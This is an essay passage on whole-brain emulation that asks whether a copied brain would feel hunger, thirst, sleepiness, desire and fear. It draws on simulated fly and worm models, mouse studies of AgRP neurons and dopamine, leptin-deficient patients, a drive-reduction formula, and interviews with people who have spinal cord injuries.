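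Another option would be to measure what neurons do instead of modeling the molecules. In the worm, a model based on Randi and colleagues' measured signals predicted spontaneous brain activity better than models based on wiring. Nobody could take such measurements in a human brain with anything like current methods. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recordings of single cells in large brains will cover only a small part of the brain for the foreseeable future, even as maps of the wiring improve. Recordings of neuromodulators and neuropeptides are even sparser.

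### Simulated flies and worms

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes the version that Eon Systems later used for its virtual fly. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, and each connection has a positive or negative sign that depends on its neurotransmitter.

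The model did well on feeding. According to a passage from the 2024 paper, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, activating the simulated sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Futurism also reports that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but the quoted passage is only about which neurons take part. This is still good evidence that wiring and signs alone can explain some simple behaviours, including feeding.

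The model doesn't explain appetite. A fly that has gone without food for a day will reach for weaker sugar than one that has just eaten. Nothing in the model represents when the fly last ate, so the model's response to sugar can't depend on that. The model has no hormones or internal needs. It also has no neuromodulators in the sense used here, because a plus or minus sign can make a neuron more or less likely to fire but can't change how it responds to its other inputs.

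Eon's program connects this brain model to a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, it turns events in the virtual world into currents in the brain model's sensory neurons, then reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two types control turning, another controls forward speed, and another extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The inputs that Digitaltoo lists are contact with food, dust on the antennae and things the fly sees. These all come from outside the fly, and none depends on its blood sugar or how full its gut is, so the simulated body apparently has no needs.

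Digitaltoo calls the result a biological brain running in silicon. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon more modestly describes the fly as a work in progress and a first step. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that Eon had not released the code that joins the brain to the body, which made the claim hard for outsiders to check.

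More virtual flies appeared in September 2026, after the Janelia research campus released a wiring diagram of a male fly's entire central nervous system. People posted videos of them playing the computer games Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most do not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies", he writes. The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had been trained on a single song and didn't work on others, so it was hardly using its vision. Learning one song by rote also doesn't show whether the fly wants to play.

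Simulated worms have similar gaps. Some have virtual bodies, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that brain models in general still largely omit neuromodulation. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates a core group of neurons that make the worm crawl forwards or backwards, and compares the results with Randi and colleagues' measurements. Without a stimulus, the simulated neurons' activity settled into a steady state. A real worm that runs out of food starts to search for more. In a model like this, the need for food would have to come from outside the simulated group.

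Because of these omissions, no existing whole-brain simulation tests whether a copied brain would have drives. They don't show that the chemistry is impossible to simulate, since Shiu's team was studying how circuits handle taste and grooming and could do that without simulating hunger. A fairer test would be whether a virtual fly searched harder for food as its simulated energy ran down and stopped eating when it was full, because of the same chemicals acting on the same neurons as in a real fly. Newer maps may help. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports on a 2026 map that traces how the fly's central nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, which earlier maps omitted.

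### How much detail is enough?

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a wiring diagram could ever be enough, because it leaves out chemistry that affects the mind. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing any connections. Antidepressants that act on serotonin also target a chemical rather than the wiring. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore be in quite different moods, or belong to people with different temperaments. A copy of an energetic person's wiring might turn out to be a "sickly sloth". Mandelbaum considers the missing body a lesser problem. Like Kurzweil, he expects that anyone who could copy a whole brain would find it far easier to add senses, muscles and a world to interact with.

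Mandelbaum thinks that either the biological naturalists are right and a simulation would not be conscious, or the organisation that matters for the mind includes processes inside neurons, and perhaps far smaller ones. A functionalist could accept the second option, but the engineers would then need much more information. If they had to copy the brain molecule by molecule, he thinks emulation would be unfeasible for a very long time. He adds that without the right chemistry, a copy might also have no motivation, in which case it would do nothing.

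This is a good argument against emulation from wiring alone, and the worm experiments, which he doesn't discuss, make it stronger. It is less effective against Sandberg and Bostrom, whose list of possible levels of detail already includes models that track neurotransmitters and other molecules. A model can also be much more detailed than a wiring diagram without copying every molecule. An antidepressant affects mood by changing the level of serotonin around neurons with certain receptors. To reproduce this, a model would need to include the serotonin, the receptors and probably some of the cascades inside the cells, but not the position of every molecule. The crab peptides that converge on one current are a small example, since a modeller could leave out the steps in between.

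Researchers could also map the chemistry one behaviour at a time. *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* (Diao, Elliott and colleagues, 2017) examines the sequence of movements by which a developing fly sheds its old outer layer. Several chemicals control this sequence, acting as hormones in the body and as neuromodulators in the brain. The team identified the neurons that respond to each chemical and found that these neurons form a hierarchy of layers. A similar map for hunger or fear in a mammal would be a much bigger project, but far smaller than mapping every molecule in the brain.

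Linssen and Koene (2025) argue in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that engineers should choose the level of detail by testing. Every added mechanism makes a model more like the original brain but requires more data and computing power, and nobody can tell in advance which mechanisms are worth including. They propose two sets of tests to measure fidelity, meaning how closely the emulation matches the person. One set would compare the activity of the simulated network with that of real neurons, including how often they fire and how synchronized their firing is. The other would give the person and the emulation the same psychological tests.

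Dopamine is one example. People have different versions of the COMT gene, which makes an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have linked one common variation in the gene to better working memory. Working memory is easy to test with the N-back task, in which people watch a series of letters and respond whenever one matches the letter shown a certain number of steps earlier. Engineers could build two copies of someone, one with the person's own rate of dopamine breakdown and one with an average rate, and compare both copies' scores with the original's. If the scores were equally close, the engineers could use the average rate. A copy should match the original even where the original does poorly, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should also find reading difficult.

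This is a sensible way to settle a question that nobody can answer from theory, but the tests would have to cover drives and emotions. The tests Linssen and Koene describe mostly measure memory, attention, language, movement and social skills. They include a questionnaire about mystical experiences, but nothing about hunger or fear. An engineer who relied on them might remove a mechanism that doesn't affect card sorting but strongly affects how long someone stays angry. Drugs would be useful additional tests. If the original person became drowsy on an antihistamine or jittery after two coffees, a simulated dose should do the same to the copy. If it didn't, something would be wrong with the model's receptors or cascades.

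The timing of the tests would also matter. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body could change someone's personality, needs and desires, so they suggest testing soon after the upload, before the experience of being an upload changes the person. But some of the chemistry that affects emotion works slowly, through gene expression and through glands that take weeks to grow or shrink. A copy could pass every test on its first day and become less like the original over the next two months. By then it would be hard to tell whether the change came from a modelling error or was a reasonable reaction to life as a computer program.

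## What produces hunger, thirst and other drives?

The simulated fly extends its proboscis towards sugar however recently it ate, because nothing in the model tracks the body's needs. In mammals, neuroscientists have found many of the neurons that track these needs, and can switch them on and off in living mice. By doing so, they can make a well-fed mouse behave as if it were starving. This tests fairly directly whether hunger requires a body that is short of food.

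### From an empty stomach to a search for food

Two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus have opposite effects on appetite. AgRP neurons, named after a neuropeptide they release, make an animal eat. POMC neurons, which lie among them, make it eat less.

The slowest signal that reaches the appetite neurons is leptin, a hormone that fat cells release into the blood. People with more fat have more leptin, and the level falls during a fast. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* explains that leptin excites POMC neurons and quiets AgRP neurons, so appetite rises when leptin falls. Insulin also reduces appetite. Ghrelin, a hormone that comes mainly from an empty stomach, increases it, and so does a sharp drop in blood sugar.

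Nerves act much faster than hormones. The vagus nerves carry signals about how far the stomach has stretched and what has reached the gut. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes recordings in which the sight and smell of food quietened AgRP neurons within seconds, too quickly for any hormone to be the cause, and often before the mouse had taken a bite.

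AgRP neurons then influence motivation. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* describes how they act through another part of the hypothalamus to affect dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region that affects how hard an animal will work for a reward. The hormones also act on dopamine neurons more directly. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, note that these neurons have receptors for ghrelin, which excites them, and for leptin and insulin, which inhibit them. Active AgRP neurons also make mice less anxious and more willing to take risks, so a copy that never got hungry might be slightly more cautious than the original.

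### Switching hunger on

Researchers often control AgRP neurons with optogenetics, giving the cells a light-sensitive protein and shining light on them through a fine optical fibre. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), activating only 800 AgRP neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice needed no training, and they ate rather than drank. They ate more when the light reached more neurons or flashed faster. Stimulating POMC neurons reduced food intake and body weight.

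Eating could be a reflex, so it matters whether the mice would also work for food. In *Rapid, reversible activation of AgRP neurons drives feeding behavior in mice*, Krashes, Roth and Lowell (2011) gave AgRP neurons an artificial receptor that responds only to a particular drug. Six mice with unlimited food at home learned to poke a hole with their noses to get a pellet. The researchers then required more pokes for each successive pellet and recorded when the mouse gave up. After an injection of the drug, the well-fed mice worked about as hard as mice that had fasted. With no food in the cage, the drug made them move around more, as if searching for it. Reducing the activity of the same neurons in hungry mice made them eat less.

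The sight of food silences AgRP neurons, so they should be quiet during a meal, and it was unclear how they make an animal eat. Chen and colleagues stimulated the neurons for an hour with no food available, stopped, and then let the mice eat. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate in the test from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect grew with longer stimulation, up to about 30 minutes, and was only a little weaker if the mice had to wait half an hour for the food. The mice also worked for food, pressing the lever that delivered pellets 223 times on average and a dummy lever 28 times.

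So hunger outlasts the activity that causes it, probably because AgRP neurons also release neuropeptide Y, whose effects persist (*Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*). A brain model that included AgRP neurons and all their connections, but treated every signal as a brief pulse, might stop being hungry as soon as food arrived.

### Thirst

Thirst starts in two small structures at the front of the brain, the subfornical organ and the OVLT. They lie outside the blood-brain barrier, so their neurons can sense the blood directly. These neurons become more active when the blood gets too concentrated or its volume falls. Oka, Ye and Zuker found that the subfornical organ contains one group of cells that triggers thirst and another that suppresses it (*Thirst Driving and Suppressing Signals Encoded by Distinct Neural Populations*, 2015).

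When Chen and colleagues stimulated the first group of neurons, mice that weren't short of water licked a water spout 508 times on average, compared with 3 times for unstimulated mice. But an hour of stimulation before the water was available didn't change how much they drank afterwards, so this kind of thirst, unlike hunger, lasted only while the neurons were active.

In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (2017), Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether mice dislike having these neurons switched on. They stimulated the neurons continuously and gave each mouse two levers, one of which paused the stimulation. The mice learned to press that lever, apparently because they wanted the signal to stop, much as a thirsty person wants relief. Chen and colleagues found that activity in AgRP neurons was positively reinforcing, which is surprising because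 people generally find hunger unpleasant. Leib and colleagues' stimulation also raised the mice's blood pressure, so a simulated body would have to respond to thirst as well as cause it.

A simulated body would also have to stop thirst at the right time. Augustine points out in a doctoral thesis on the thirst circuit that the body takes 15 to 30 minutes to start absorbing water. Animals stop drinking well before that because the brain uses signals from the mouth, throat and gut as well as the concentration of the blood. In classic experiments, drinking relieved thirst for a while even when the water drained straight out of the oesophagus. If engineers supplied only the blood concentration, a thirsty copy might go on drinking for 15 minutes.

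Neuroscientists don't fully understand what happens between these neurons and the decision to drink. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review, says a complete account is still difficult to put together. Other brain regions are also involved. *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* found that stimulating certain cells in the amygdala made mice drink when they didn't need water. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that accurate parts are enough, an emulation would not require a complete account, but a program that merely added a "thirst module" would require one.

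The stimulation experiments show that a brain can produce hunger or thirst when the body doesn't need food or water, but not that it could do so without a body. The mice still had stomachs, tongues and circulating hormones, and their brains had spent weeks learning what food and water do. A copied adult brain would also have learned this, however, and the light and the designer drug are crude substitutes for a natural signal. If they are good enough to make a mouse work for food, a calculated leptin level would probably be good enough for a simulated brain.

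### People without leptin

A few people are born unable to make working leptin. They have plenty of body fat, but their brains receive no signal of it. According to *Hypothalamic obesity*, they have an intense drive to eat, find food highly rewarding and rarely feel full. They become obese from the first year of life, and fat can make up 55 to 60% of their weight. *Genetic strategies to understand physiological pathways regulating body weight* describes them looking for food soon after finishing a meal. Leptin injections reduce their hunger to normal levels and help them feel full.

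This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that the signal is what matters. The patients have fat but lack one hormone, leptin, which doctors can inject. Leptin is also a clear case of a low-bandwidth signal with enormous effects.

To reproduce a person's hunger, a simulation would have to match how leptin acts as well as how much of it there is. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes a nine-year-old girl and her six-year-old brother who were severely obese and constantly hungry. Blood tests detected leptin, but a small defect made it inactive. Treatment with normal leptin quickly improved their eating. By contrast, *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* explains that most people with obesity have plenty of working leptin but respond weakly to it, so extra leptin isn't a general treatment. An engineer who copied such a person's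 leptin level into a brain with average sensitivity would probably produce someone with much less appetite than the original.

Leptin is also only one of several signals that affect hunger. In *Leptin alters energy intake and fat mass but not energy expenditure*, lean people fasted for 72 hours on either leptin or a placebo, then ate as much as they liked. They ate 17.3% less after the fast with leptin. This is close to a clamping experiment in humans, although it had only 13 participants. With the treatment, their leptin didn't fall as it normally would in a fast, but they were still hungry, presumably because of other signals such as ghrelin and an empty gut. To keep a copy from getting hungry, engineers would have to hold most of these signals steady at once.

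### Mice without dopamine

A brain can also receive the right signals from the body but fail to act on them. *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995) describes mice bred so that their dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The mice seemed normal at birth, but within a few weeks they hardly moved and stopped eating. Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues report in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice* (1999) that such mice starve to death at about three weeks old, even with food in the cage.

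A daily injection of L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, keeps these mice alive. Within minutes of their first injections, they became more active and ate more than normal mice. Each dose worked for six to nine hours, during which they ate and drank most of what they needed for the day.

The mice's dopamine neurons and their branches looked normal, as did most features of the cells they connect to. A wiring diagram of this brain would therefore look much like that of a healthy mouse. Mandelbaum feared that a copy without the right chemistry would be a mind that does nothing, and these mice are perhaps the clearest example.

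A simulation doesn't need a very accurate dopamine level to reproduce eating. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, restoring dopamine to about 10% of normal in the striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens, is enough for normal feeding. A copy whose dopamine level was wrong by a factor of two might still eat, though it might not have the original's energy or ambition.

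It is less clear what these mice have lost. One common interpretation is that they need dopamine to want food but not to like it. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* supports this by noting that mice without dopamine still strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. Mice that lack leptin normally overeat, but not if they also lack dopamine, as the title of *Dopamine is required for hyperphagia in Lepob/ob mice* indicates. Without dopamine, even full-strength hunger signals seem to produce little eating.

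But the mice may also have physical trouble eating. *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice* reports that they started eating about as often as normal mice, even 72 hours after their last dose of L-DOPA. They ate less in total, and they had difficulty with hard pellets, so the researchers gave them a soft gel. Some of them may have wanted food but struggled to eat it, like a person with severe Parkinson's disease, rather than lacked an appetite.

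### Sleep and sexual desire

Sleepiness builds up over hours, partly because active brain cells produce a chemical called adenosine as they use energy. Adenosine makes the neurons that keep a person awake less active, and caffeine works by blocking its receptors. A separate clock in the hypothalamus makes people sleepier at night and is set mainly by light. Most of these processes happen inside the brain, so a detailed enough copy of it should get tired without a body.

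However, a simulated neuron doesn't burn fuel. The computer uses electricity, but that produces no adenosine in the model. The copy might never feel sleepy unless the program calculated how much energy each neuron would have used and how much adenosine would have built up as a result. It could still need sleep for other reasons, for instance if the brain's way of storing memories depends on it.

Sexual desire depends partly on testosterone and oestrogens, which come mostly from the testes, ovaries and adrenal glands. These hormones act on the brain largely by changing which genes its cells use, so their effects develop over days or weeks. When a man's testosterone falls very low, for example during treatment for prostate cancer, his desire usually declines over weeks or months, though it doesn't always disappear. Memories, habits and attraction to a particular person also affect desire, and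 these would be copied with the brain.

The drives also affect one another. *Hypothalamic obesity* reports that people without leptin have low levels of sex hormones, because the brain does not stimulate the glands properly. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals, according to Keramati and Gutkin. So engineers who left out leptin because they had no interest in simulating hunger could also weaken the copy's sexual desire.

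### Drive as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin have a mathematical theory of how bodily needs turn into motivation. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has a current level *h*ᵢ and an ideal level, or set point, *s*ᵢ. The drive is the overall distance between them:

*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*s*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

*H* stands for all the current levels together, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows with distance. If an outcome such as a meal changes the levels by *K*, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

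*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

In the simplest case, there is one quantity, and *n* and *m* both equal 1. If the set point is 100 units of energy and the current state is 80, the drive is 20. A meal worth 15 units raises the state to 95 and lowers the drive to 5, so the reward is 15. A second meal of the same size would raise the state to 110 and the drive to 10. Its reward would be −5, so the animal does better to stop eating after the first meal.

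This version has an obvious fault, because a meal that adds 15 is just as rewarding to an animal at 60 as to one at 80. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that *n* is larger than *m* and both are larger than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the distance. The reward from the meal is then 400 − 25 = 375 at a state of 80, but 1,600 − 625 = 975 at 60. Drives also compete, so if the animal at 80 is equally short of water, the reward from the same meal falls to about 165. Any unrelated need reduces the reward in the same way, so Keramati and Gutkin think the formula can explain the effect of hunger on sex.

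Digestion is slow, so the brain can't wait for a meal to affect the body before calculating the reward. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain estimates *K* from taste and smell, and calculates the reward from that estimate. This would explain why, in one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to their stomachs. It would also explain why saccharin is rewarding although it has no calories.

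The estimate is important for working out what happens to a copy with a clamped signal. In the simple version of the theory, with a meal that tastes as if it is worth 15:

| Simulated body | Drive before eating | Reward from the taste | Drive after eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes normally, starts at 80 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Clamped at 100 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| Clamped at 80 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

A copy clamped at 100 is never hungry, and an ordinary meal appeals to it as little as a second dinner would to someone who is full. It might still overeat dessert. Keramati and Gutkin account for very tasty food by adding a bonus to the reward that doesn't depend on need. If the bonus outweighed the penalty for overshooting on the first slice of cake, it would also do so on every later slice, because eating would never make the copy any fuller.

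A copy clamped at 80 is always moderately hungry. It keeps eating because each meal tastes rewarding but doesn't reduce its hunger. Animals can learn that a taste is misleading, so after enough of these meals, the copy's estimate of food's value could fall towards zero. It would then stop looking for food while its drive stayed at 20, which might be worse than continuing to eat.

A copy could also react wrongly because of what it learned in its old body. Keramati and Gutkin describe animals that received an injection of alcohol every day after a particular cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A copied brain would bring many learned responses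 like this with it, such as releasing insulin before its usual lunchtime. If its new body ran on a different schedule, some of these responses would push the body away from its set point until the brain learned new ones.

The theory simplifies a lot. No single number in a real body represents "energy", and AgRP neurons become less active at the sight of food, before the drive in the formula has changed. Sexual desire doesn't fit well either, since it isn't clear what it would be a shortage of. But a program can follow the formula with a few lines of code, and Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals learned to seek water when they were short of it and to stop when they had enough. By that standard, a simple program can already have something like thirst. To get hungry the way a particular person does, a copy of that person would have to produce hunger through its own AgRP neurons, hormone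 receptors and dopamine.

### The drives a copy would start with

If engineers ran a copied brain with no body and set every missing hormone to zero, it would probably still be hungry. Its AgRP neurons would respond to zero leptin as if the body had no fat left, and zero insulin would have a similar effect. The copy could be ravenous, like people born without leptin, though the absence of ghrelin might reduce the hunger somewhat. Critics who say that a mind without a body would lack hunger overlook that the brain needs signals from the body to stop being hungry, not only to start.

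Thirst would differ from hunger because the neurons that produce it respond to concentrated blood and to angiotensin II, a hormone that rises when blood volume or pressure falls. If the program set both signals to zero, the copy would probably not be thirsty. Zero isn't a neutral setting for either drive, so engineers who wanted a copy with no particular needs would have to give it the values of someone who had recently eaten and drunk. It would then have almost no hunger or thirst, but it would keep the circuits for both, which would start working again as soon as the inputs changed.

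If the copy had a simulated body that used up energy and water, its hunger and thirst would come and go much as a person's do, as long as the brain model included the receptors, the slow neuropeptides and enough dopamine. The engineers could also leave out the body and activate the AgRP neurons directly, as Krashes and colleagues did with a drug. The copy would then get hungry whenever the engineers chose, and food would relieve its hunger only if they programmed the neurons to respond to eating.

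Sleepiness would depend the least on a body, provided the model tracked adenosine. Sexual desire would need hormones, but a copy running without them might not notice a difference for the first week or two.

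## Do emotions need feedback from the body?

Activating a few hundred neurons makes a well-fed mouse eat, so hunger can start in the brain. Where fear starts is less clear. When a lorry sounds its horn at a pedestrian, the pedestrian's heart pounds, and nerves and hormones carry signals of the change back to the brain. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1880s about what this feedback does. Some think fear consists of sensing it, some that it only makes fear stronger, and some that it hardly matters. A simulated mind without a body would feel no fear on the first view and almost normal fear on the third.

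### Five accounts of fear

The American psychologist William James and the Danish physician Carl Lange independently published much the same theory, as James recalls in *The Physical Basis of Emotion*. On this theory, the horn sets off the racing heart and tense muscles as reflexes, and the feeling of fear is the pedestrian's awareness of those changes. They disagreed about which changes matter. According to Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, James meant changes in the organs, glands and muscles, while Lange concentrated on the circulation.

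James argued for the theory with a thought experiment. Imagine a strong emotion, then subtract every bodily symptom from it, and he claimed that only a cold judgement remains. This is weak evidence, because people may not be able to imagine accurately what they would feel without a body. If James was right, a copy with no bodily signals would judge the lorry dangerous but not feel afraid. A simulated body could fix this by supplying the signals. (Whether the copy would be conscious of anything is a separate question.)

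The physiologist Walter Cannon criticized the theory in the 1920s. He noted that cats still behaved emotionally after surgeons had removed their entire sympathetic nervous system, and that people with spinal injuries still reported emotions. He also argued that the internal organs respond too slowly to explain sudden feelings, and that they respond in much the same way to fear, rage and fever. Cannon thought emotion arises in the brain. If he was right, a good enough copy of the brain would have emotions without a body.

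In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer proposed, as a compromise, that an emotion needs both bodily arousal, such as a racing heart, and an explanation for it. In their theory, the arousal sets the strength of the emotion, and the explanation determines whether it is fear, anger or joy. Later experiments found that people who had just exercised reacted more strongly to something that provoked an emotion. But Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, point out that playing people a fake recording of their own heart speeding up had a similar effect in another experiment. Perhaps a simulated mind would only need to believe that its heart was racing.

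The neurologist Antonio Damasio described two routes to a feeling. In the body loop, the brain changes the body and then senses the change. In the "as-if" loop, regions such as the amygdala and prefrontal cortex act directly on the brain's map of the body, putting it in roughly the state that a pounding heart would produce, even if the heart hasn't changed. Damasio thought that the brain learns this shortcut from real bodily responses, and that the resulting feeling is fainter than one that comes from the body. A copied adult brain would already have learned the shortcut. The recent critique *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses "rather overwhelming" and treats Damasio's theory as a weakened version of James's. That objection applies mainly to the body loop. If the as-if loop exists, Damasio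 should expect emotion without bodily feedback.

In the newest of the five accounts, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett each propose that the brain constantly predicts what is happening inside the body and uses incoming signals to correct the prediction. In Seth's theory, an emotional feeling is the brain's best guess about the state of the body and its causes. Barrett adds that the brain makes this guess using learned concepts, such as "fear".

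A standard formula for combining a prediction with a measurement shows what this could mean for a copy:

estimate = (*w*ₚ × prediction + *w*ₛ × signal) / (*w*ₚ + *w*ₛ)

The weights *w*ₚ and *w*ₛ represent how much the brain relies on the prediction and the signal. Suppose that at the sound of the horn the brain predicts a heart rate of 120, but the copy's simulated heart is stuck at 70. If the brain relies on both equally, its estimate is 95. If it relies on the signal three times as much as the prediction, the estimate is 82.5. If there is no signal, *w*ₛ is zero and the estimate is 120. So a copy with no heart could be more frightened than a copy whose heart rate never changes.

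This is only an illustration, since neither Seth nor Barrett thinks that fear is an estimate of heart rate. Some of the nerve fibres from the heart and lungs fire all the time in a living person, so a brain might interpret complete silence from them as a stopped heart rather than as a missing signal. The brain also learns from its errors, so if the copy kept predicting a heart rate of 120 and getting 70, it would probably come to predict a calmer body, and its fear could fade over weeks.

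| Account | Copy with no bodily signals | Copy with bodily signals clamped at rest |
|---|---|---|
| James and Lange | Judges danger but feels no fear | The same |
| Cannon | Feels fear | Feels fear |
| Schachter and Singer | Feels little, unless it believes it is aroused | The same |
| Damasio | Feels a fainter fear through the as-if loop | Probably the same |
| Seth and Barrett | Feels fear, at least at first | Feels less fear, and less still as it learns |

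### Thinking mad, not shaking mad

A spinal cord injury interrupts signals in both directions between the brain and the body below the injury, so a higher injury cuts off more of the body. According to *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, injuries at or above the sixth thoracic segment, roughly mid-chest, disrupt the brain's control of the sympathetic nerves. If James was right, people with higher injuries should have weaker feelings.

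Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, interviewed 25 male veterans, five with injuries at each of five levels of the spine. Their injuries were between 2 and 17 years old. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from after it, and to compare the feelings. The answers about fear fit James's theory well:

| Level of injury | Much less fear | Less | No change | More |
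|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper chest | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower chest | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lower back | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Base of the spine | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The three men who had become more fearful all described incidents involving falls. Two of them walked with crutches and the third had an artificial leg, so they had good reason to fear falling. Anger declined in 20 of the 25 men and sexual excitement in 24, again with the largest declines after higher injuries.

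The men with high injuries still reacted to danger and insult. One, whose fishing boat started to sink some way from shore, said he was afraid but didn't feel the trapped panic he would have felt before. Another, paralysed from the neck down, described his anger as "thinking mad, not shaking mad". A third still shouted and swore at injustice because he had learned that people would otherwise take advantage of him, but he said there was no heat in it. Hohmann used this man's description to answer Cannon, suggesting that an animal that snarls after surgery may also be acting angry without feeling it. If he was right, a copy could also behave angrily out of habit while feeling little anger.

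One of Hohmann's results doesn't fit a general loss of emotion. All but two of the men had become more sentimental, weeping or getting a lump in the throat at church, at films and when saying goodbye. Hohmann suggested that mild depression or adjusting to disability might explain it. But tears and the throat depend on nerves of the head and neck that bypass the spinal cord, so a follower of James could argue that the men felt more of the one emotion whose bodily signals they still had.

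Hohmann's method has serious problems. He knew the men, had a theory to test and scored the answers himself. The men had to compare their current feelings with memories often more than a decade old. He also asked for a notable experience from before the injury but only a comparable one from after it, which could make the later feeling seem weaker. He had no comparison group, so some of the decline in anger might be due to age. An earlier interviewer, McKelligott, had found few changes in a group that included some of the same men. Those men told Hohmann they had hidden the truth from McKelligott because they didn't want him to think them odd. If so, their answers depended on who was asking.

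### The attempt to repeat it

Bermond and colleagues repeated the study in the Netherlands with 37 patients and a stricter method. They trained interviewers who had no stake in either theory, and they matched the two experiences on what had happened and how much was at stake for the patient. Patients marked which statements on a list applied to each experience, rather than giving a general impression. Some statements were about the body, such as having shaky hands, and others were about thoughts and urges, such as wanting to be comforted.

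| Average score | Before injury | After injury |
|---|---|---|
| Fear, thoughts and urges | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Fear, bodily sensations | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Anger, thoughts and urges | 14.8 | 16.7 |
| Anger, bodily sensations | 4.7 | 4.8 |

Only the rise in the first row was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from Hohmann's result. The fear scores come from the 23 patients who could remember two comparable frights. Patients with higher injuries reported fewer bodily sensations of fear, but their thoughts and urges were no weaker. When the researchers asked directly about the intensity of fear, 12 patients said it had increased, 5 said it had decreased and 19 saw no change. The 14 patients with neck injuries also tended to report stronger emotions overall.

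Bermond and colleagues suspect that Hohmann unintentionally led his patients to emphasise what they had lost. In interviews after their own study, they told patients that most theories of emotion give the body an important role, and about 20% of the patients then changed their minds about their own emotions. This counts against both Hohmann's results and Bermond's, since it suggests that people don't have a very firm idea of how strong their feelings are. A serious injury also gives people more to be upset about, so a patient's fear could increase even if the loss of feedback made each fright a little weaker.

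It is hard to explain all the bodily sensations in these interviews as signals from the body. Bermond and colleagues' patients described emotional feelings in parts of the body that they could no longer feel, much as people feel pain in an amputated limb. The researchers treat these phantom feelings as one reason why bodily sensations had not declined more. Damasio's as-if loop would produce such feelings, because the brain still has its map of the body and can activate it. A copy of an adult brain would have the same map, so it might feel sensations such as a sinking stomach even without a body.

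The as-if loop might fade without real bodily responses to refresh it. That could help reconcile the two studies, since Hohmann's patients had been injured for a median of 11 years and Bermond's for an average of about 5. But Hohmann's figures don't support the idea. His five men with neck injuries had lost the most feeling after an average of 6 years, while the five with injuries at the base of the spine had lost the least after about 12.

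Other early studies mostly agree with Bermond and colleagues, who summarise several of them. In 1985 Lowe and Carroll asked 29 people with spinal injuries about eight emotions, from affection to hate, and found no overall change. Linton found that 20 men with paralysis of all four limbs reacted to sexual pictures much as 20 able-bodied men did. Jasnos and Hakmiller found weaker responses to such pictures in patients with neck injuries, but all of those patients were in hospital, which may have made sexual fantasy harder. In 1988 Chwalisz, Diener and Gallagher compared patients with spinal injuries to people who used wheelchairs for other reasons. The patients with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, some of them stronger than before the injury.

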